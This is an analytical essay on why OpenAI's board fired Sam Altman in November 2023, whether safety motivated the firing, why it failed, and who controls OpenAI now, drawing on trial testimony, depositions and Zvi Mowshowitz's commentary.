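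The people involved don't divide neatly into factions either. Sutskever was leading research on how to control future AI systems, yet he had at one point supported Toner's removal, and he opposed the merger with Anthropic. Murati supplied the screenshot behind the best-documented safety allegation, which concerned the GPT-4 Turbo review. But she testified that her complaint was "about Sam creating chaos", not about safety, according to the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. If the main source of that allegation did not see it as part of a dispute over safety, the allegation is weak evidence that the firing was about safety.

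The connection to safety is clearer in Toner's case. Her paper praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. Altman complained that a director had criticised the company, but her criticism was about safety. Mowshowitz says that worries about safety advocates motivated Altman's move against her. If that move helped cause the firing, as he also believes, then a disagreement connected with safety contributed to it through Altman's motives, whatever the directors' own motives were.

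The test gives a different result if the untruths stay the same and the company changes. It is hard to imagine the board of a fast-growing accounting software company firing a celebrated chief executive over these complaints. The directors might have reprimanded him and kept him on. OpenAI's directors thought they were overseeing the development of a technology that could become extremely dangerous, and they would depend on Altman to tell them if it did. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher", which Piedmont Exedra takes to mean the stakes for AI safety.

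### What the directors and executives said about their motives

Toner has consistently denied that the board tried to slow OpenAI down. In November 2023 she said publicly that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and her 2026 testimony about honesty and resistance to oversight fits this. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, also said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. But he relied on what the directors told him, and Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that even Shear could not get a full explanation from them, so his statement adds little to Toner's.

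Sutskever's reasons are harder to separate from safety. His memo complained that Altman's behaviour was reducing trust and productivity at the company, according to Fortune (2026), which sounds like an ordinary management problem. But he also concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", according to a passage from the New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes. At the trial he said more broadly that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. His concern about safety was therefore part of a broader concern about how dishonesty would affect any ambitious project.

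The New Yorker also reported that Sutskever did not think Altman should have his "finger on the button". Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) gives a fuller version of the remark, in which the button is AGI, and reports that Murati also told directors she was uncomfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. Her discomfort is hard to reconcile with her testimony that her concern was not about safety, unless she meant that a chaotic manager was the wrong person to lead such a project. She and Sutskever were worried about who would be in charge of a much more powerful future model, and neither remark suggests that a particular existing model alarmed them.

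Sutskever said in his deposition that he expects whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing such a person will be like choosing between politicians. He described this as his view "right now", so he may not have held it in 2023.

In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (November 2025), Mowshowitz took the deposition as confirmation that the firing was "mostly not a fight over AI safety and not motivated by safety", but about "ordinary business issues". He stressed that Sutskever had wanted Altman out for a year and had waited until departures left the board without a majority friendly to Altman. In his telling, Sutskever and Murati had good reasons to act, and Altman's attempt to oust Toner with a lie gave the board another reason. He also quotes Daniel Eth, a commentator on AI, who called the firing "overwhelmingly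 an Ilya & Mira led effort" in which EA played a minor part and became the scapegoat. Mowshowitz calls the scapegoating "a brilliant response" that buried Altman's misdeeds and helped him remake the board.

The deposition supports much of this. If the person pushing hardest for the firing was a long-serving chief scientist who disliked the Anthropic merger, it makes little sense to call the firing an EA operation. The deposition also weakens the idea that the outside directors had been looking for an excuse to slow the company down, since they acted after senior executives complained to them.

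But Mowshowitz adds that this is what he "said at the time", which is only partly true. In November 2023 he called the crisis a fight over control of OpenAI, its board "and its direction". He wrote that the outside directors wanted to avoid fuelling a race between AI companies, and presumed that McCauley shared Toner's concern about existential risk. His list of possible grounds for the firing included OpenAI's reported lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act and the expansion of its products, which he assumed had gone ahead despite safety concerns. These are disagreements about AI policy. He was entitled to change his mind, since he had warned that nobody outside knew the board's motives, but he understates how much his view has changed.

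The two accounts can be reconciled. The directors thought it so important to be able to check the chief executive because of their beliefs about AI, and they concluded from Altman's conduct that they couldn't. On that reading, Mowshowitz is right that the firing was mostly not a fight over safety policy, because no decision about a model or its release date caused it. His stronger claim, that safety did not motivate the firing, doesn't fit what Sutskever and McCauley have said under oath.

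## Why the firing failed, and who controls OpenAI now

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal right to fire Altman, but within five days he was back and most of them had agreed to leave. The board had formal control of OpenAI, meaning the legal right to decide, but lacked effective control, meaning the ability to enforce its decisions. Altman had often said in public that "the board can fire me" and that this was important. Mowshowitz lists the remark first among his key facts from Hagey's excerpt, and adds that Altman was really in charge and did everything in his power to stay in charge.

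### Counting the votes

OpenAI had nine directors in early 2023. Mowshowitz counts five of them as loyal to Altman, even without Sutskever. He seems to mean Altman, Brockman and the three directors who left that year: Reid Hoffman (a co-founder of LinkedIn), Will Hurd (a former congressman) and Zilis. The exits, which Sutskever recalled as "rapid departures from the board for different reasons", gave him the chance he had been waiting for.

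| Board | Votes needed for a majority | Altman's side (with Sutskever) | Other directors (with Sutskever) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine directors, early 2023 | 5 | 5 (6) | 3 (4) |
| Six directors, November 2023 | 4 | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| Five directors, if Toner had left | 3 | 2 (3) | 2 (3) |

With six directors, Sutskever could give the outside directors a majority, but he could only give Altman a tie. If Toner had left, he could have given either side a majority, so her departure would not have protected Altman from him. But Altman apparently thought Sutskever was on his side, and with Sutskever's vote, losing Toner would have given Altman the majority he needed to choose new directors. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who followed the crisis closely on LessWrong, argued that the two camps had been unable to agree on replacements and that Altman went after Toner to break the deadlock. This is an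 inference from the vote counts and press reports, and no published evidence shows how Altman counted the votes.

Removing Toner would also have been difficult. The 2016 bylaws required a majority of the directors. If those bylaws still applied and all six directors counted, Altman needed four votes and had at most three. One LessWrong reader guessed that Toner might have been barred from voting on her own removal, in which case three of the remaining five votes would have been enough.

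This is why it mattered what Sutskever believed about McCauley. Altman allegedly told him, falsely, that she thought Toner should go. With McCauley, Altman would have had exactly the four votes he needed, so Sutskever would have had reason to think that Toner's removal was almost settled and that an outside director supported it. Altman may never have intended to hold a vote, since a director who hears that most of her colleagues want her gone may resign. Gwern thought, again by inference, that Altman would have preferred a resignation because a formal vote would have exposed the struggle for control.

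Mowshowitz is too harsh when he says Altman showed "a truly epic level of incompetence" by letting three allies leave without replacing them. Zilis was a doubtful ally, given her testimony about the launch of ChatGPT. Even if she was loyal, Altman lost his own majority when the first of the three left, because he then had four votes out of eight. From then on he could not appoint anyone without Sutskever, who was already thinking about removing him.

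The other four directors weren't secure either. A reader of Mowshowitz's 2023 post asked why they had to fire Altman when they could have used their majority to add directors or take him off the board while keeping him as chief executive. Another replied, correctly, that the four were never a solid bloc. They had no votes to spare, and Sutskever changed sides within three days. Time magazine reported in December 2023 that the directors moved fast because they feared Altman would start gathering support as soon as he suspected anything.

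### Murati and the board's silence

Mowshowitz argues that the firing failed mainly because the directors kept quiet to protect Murati as their source, which lost them the support of both the staff and Murati herself. He adds that the board did not tell even Murati why it had fired Altman when it asked her to take over, which a wish to protect her cannot explain.

Evidence from the trial complicates this last point. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, starting on the Sunday evening. Around 2:30 on Monday morning, Murati told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. So they did explain themselves to her, though perhaps not until she was already trying to bring him back. She also knew much of their case beforehand,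 because she had supplied most of the screenshots.

Toner blamed Murati more than Mowshowitz does. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the decision. But she found Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Toner as saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

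Toner has an interest in sharing the blame, and Murati was not "passive" by the end of the weekend. She refused to put her name to the board's statement defending the firing and told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". On Monday morning she texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning.

Murati's two roles are easier to reconcile if she never wanted Altman fired. She testified that she had been asking him to lead clearly, and she had put her complaints to him in writing in September 2022. She could have complained about him, even to the board, without wanting to replace him. If the directors took her complaints as a sign that she would support them, they misread her. They told her about the firing too late to find out whether she would.

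They also misjudged the rest of the staff. Time reported that they had expected pressure from investors and the media, but not such a strong reaction inside the company, partly because senior leaders had come to them with concerns about Altman. Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected the employees to cheer, but in his deposition he said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

When OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever about the process, he said it was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". His memo had named people the directors might want to speak to, but he knew of no discussion among them about doing so. This made it harder for the directors to explain the firing, because they had a long list of allegations, many unchecked, from a source they did not want to name. Press reports also said that an outside lawyer had advised them to stay quiet,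 so protecting Murati was probably not their only reason for silence.

### Did Altman win, or did the board lose?

Mowshowitz has given different explanations for why the firing failed. In November 2023 he wrote that Altman played the political and communication games "masterfully", setting deadlines that passed without hurting his credibility and threatening to take everyone to Microsoft without ever committing himself to going. In March 2025 he wrote that Altman won "because the opposition played badly, not because he played so well", and that the excerpt was full of Altman's unforced errors.

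Part of the difference is that the two judgements cover different periods. Altman made most of his mistakes before the firing. He let his majority on the board disappear, and he tried to remove Toner by telling directors things about one another that they could check by comparing notes. The New Yorker reported in 2023 that some of them did. Mowshowitz's praise that year was for how skilfully Altman fought back after he was fired.

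Gwern thought critics underestimated how weak the directors' position was. Altman had built the company's legal structure, its staff and the board itself, so for years the directors had good reason to trust him. By the time they stopped trusting him, they had to act quickly and together. He also had stronger allies. Microsoft could offer every employee a job, which made the threat of a mass departure believable. Employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put in doubt. A good explanation from the board would not have removed either problem.

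But the directors did have one strong advantage, because the two executives who knew most about Altman's conduct, Murati and Sutskever, had complained about him. The directors never managed to use those complaints. In November 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that both executives refused to tell the staff or the public what had upset them, and that Murati's failure to support the board was "fatal". This seems to explain why the firing failed better than the board's clumsiness alone. If Murati had openly described the evidence on the Friday, it would have been difficult for 745 people to sign a letter complaining that it was missing.

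Mowshowitz asks readers not to dwell on the board's mistakes, because the directors who made them have gone, "whereas Altman is still CEO. And this is not a sporting event." Some readers still thought the mistakes were central. One commenter wrote that the board had been just as secretive as Altman, had tried to protect people by withholding information, and was "then surprised when it went south".

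Mowshowitz is right that the board's poor handling of the dismissal is no evidence of whether Altman deserved it. But the board's mistakes matter a lot to his other claim, that Altman now has effective control. If a competent board would have won in 2023, then the power to fire the chief executive was real and a later board might use it successfully. Otherwise, that power was always weak.

### Could OpenAI have carried on without him?

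Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI could "easily" have carried on under another chief executive. In November 2025 he wrote that the firing would have worked, and Murati could have become chief executive, if the people behind it had been open about their reasons from the start and had otherwise done it well. He also rated Altman well "above replacement" for the job, which is compatible with this view because a company can survive the loss of an unusually good chief executive.

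Murati seems to disagree. She told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement that week, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. The headline of a Chinese report on the same event, 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), attributes to her the claim that the company would have broken up if Altman had not returned. But in the statement the report quotes, she said only that she realised the board's decision could be catastrophic and felt she had to act quickly, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not.

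She was describing a company whose staff were already in revolt, while Mowshowitz was imagining a firing that the board had prepared and explained, so her account does not contradict his. It supports him a little, because she also said that she would now push harder for more information, a better transition plan and more transparency. However, she has reason to defend her choice, since she helped to start the process and then helped to reverse it. Sutskever made the same judgement at the time. Ortutay and O'Brien report his testimony that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

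It is less clear that Altman was the one threatening to destroy OpenAI. In the texts Field describes, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella needed to start preparing for "plan b", but he also wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". The offer may have been tactical, and he was making it to someone who wanted him back. Murati told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". This may be unfair to the directors, who eventually gave way. But the messages fit Mowshowitz's 2023 view, that both sides were prepared to let OpenAI collapse, better than his later view that only Altman was.

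OpenAI probably could have survived under someone other than Altman if Murati had wanted the job and the board had made its case on the first day. To say it could have done so "easily" is an exaggeration, because even with a willing successor, the board would have had to win over employees who admired Altman and whose shares had risen enormously in value under him.

### The "purge" and the agreements not to criticise

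Mowshowitz also writes that OpenAI was "effectively purged" after Altman's victory. He says that people who opposed Altman were "shown the door" and that the company lost most of its strongest alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend.

Many of these people did leave. Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May 2024. Together they had led the team working on how to control future superhuman AI. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. When Murati resigned that September, Fortune (2024) noted that no executive associated with the attempt to remove Altman would remain, and guessed that investors would be pleased.

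But "purge" implies that Altman forced them out, and the evidence for that is thin. Leike resigned in protest. Sutskever testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and Altman said he was saddened by Murati's decision. People also resign without being forced out when they have lost an internal fight. Mowshowitz himself says that OpenAI still had many excellent people working on alignment and security, and that it had handled its releases more responsibly than many competitors, though less so than Anthropic.

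In October 2026 a dispute arose over OpenAI's firing of three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email, using access that the company had given her for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove.

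OpenAI, however, said in a public statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers wrote in an open letter that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right. There is also no public evidence that Altman made the decision. The case is a reason to worry about whether safety staff can speak freely, but it cannot confirm what Mowshowitz wrote about 2024.

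His claim about OpenAI's exit agreements is better supported. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing equity they had already earned. After this became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms. Altman said he had not known about them and was embarrassed.

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether anyone had revealed anything important once they were free to talk. Another replied with a list, generated by Google's Gemini, of criticisms from Leike and from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. But both men had spoken out by the time the agreements became a scandal, so they are poor examples of what the release made possible. A third reader gave what seems a better example, the twelve former employees who later filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, and doubted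 that they could have done so under the old terms. The agreements mattered because they could have kept former staff out of public disputes for years, even if they had no secrets to reveal.

### Altman's public statements about risk

In March 2025 Mowshowitz complained that Altman and OpenAI had stopped mentioning the worst dangers of advanced AI, such as machines taking over or killing everyone. Altman was now predicting that AGI would arrive without changing people's lives much. Mowshowitz thought Altman knew better, given Altman's statements in earlier years.

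This is now out of date, since Altman is no longer silent about the danger. In November 2026 he and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal commits them to little until other companies accept it and somebody enforces it.

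### The conversion and the present board

Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that Altman was using his control of the board to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company, and that the nonprofit might get so little in return that this would be "the greatest theft in human history". The nonprofit did better than he feared. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It completed the conversion that October, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes. OpenAI announced that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, would own about 26 per cent of the new company and could appoint and remove its directors.

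The conversion also abolished a cap on investors' profits. Anything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's loss depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes, and it could be vast if the company ever builds what it is trying to build. Mowshowitz was still writing of a potential theft in November 2025, when the terms were known. Altman told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity". He has a point, because investors valued the company at $852 billion by then, and even a minority stake is worth a great deal. Musk asked the court to undo the conversion, but he lost because he sued too late, which left open whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

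The Foundation's directors therefore still have formal control. Altman has been one of them since March 2024, when he regained his seat and three new directors joined. He told the jury that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think AGI could be "under the control of any one person". Mowshowitz thinks it would take "a ten times worse set of behaviors" for the board to act against Altman again. That is plausible, because any director who considers doing so will remember what happened to Toner and McCauley, and the executives who supplied the evidence against him have left.

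Nobody has tried to fire Altman since 2023, so his effective control of OpenAI remains untested. That attempt failed when the directors would not explain their decision and their chosen successor wanted him back. A board that published its reasons and had a willing replacement ready would have a better chance, though it would still need the staff to stay.
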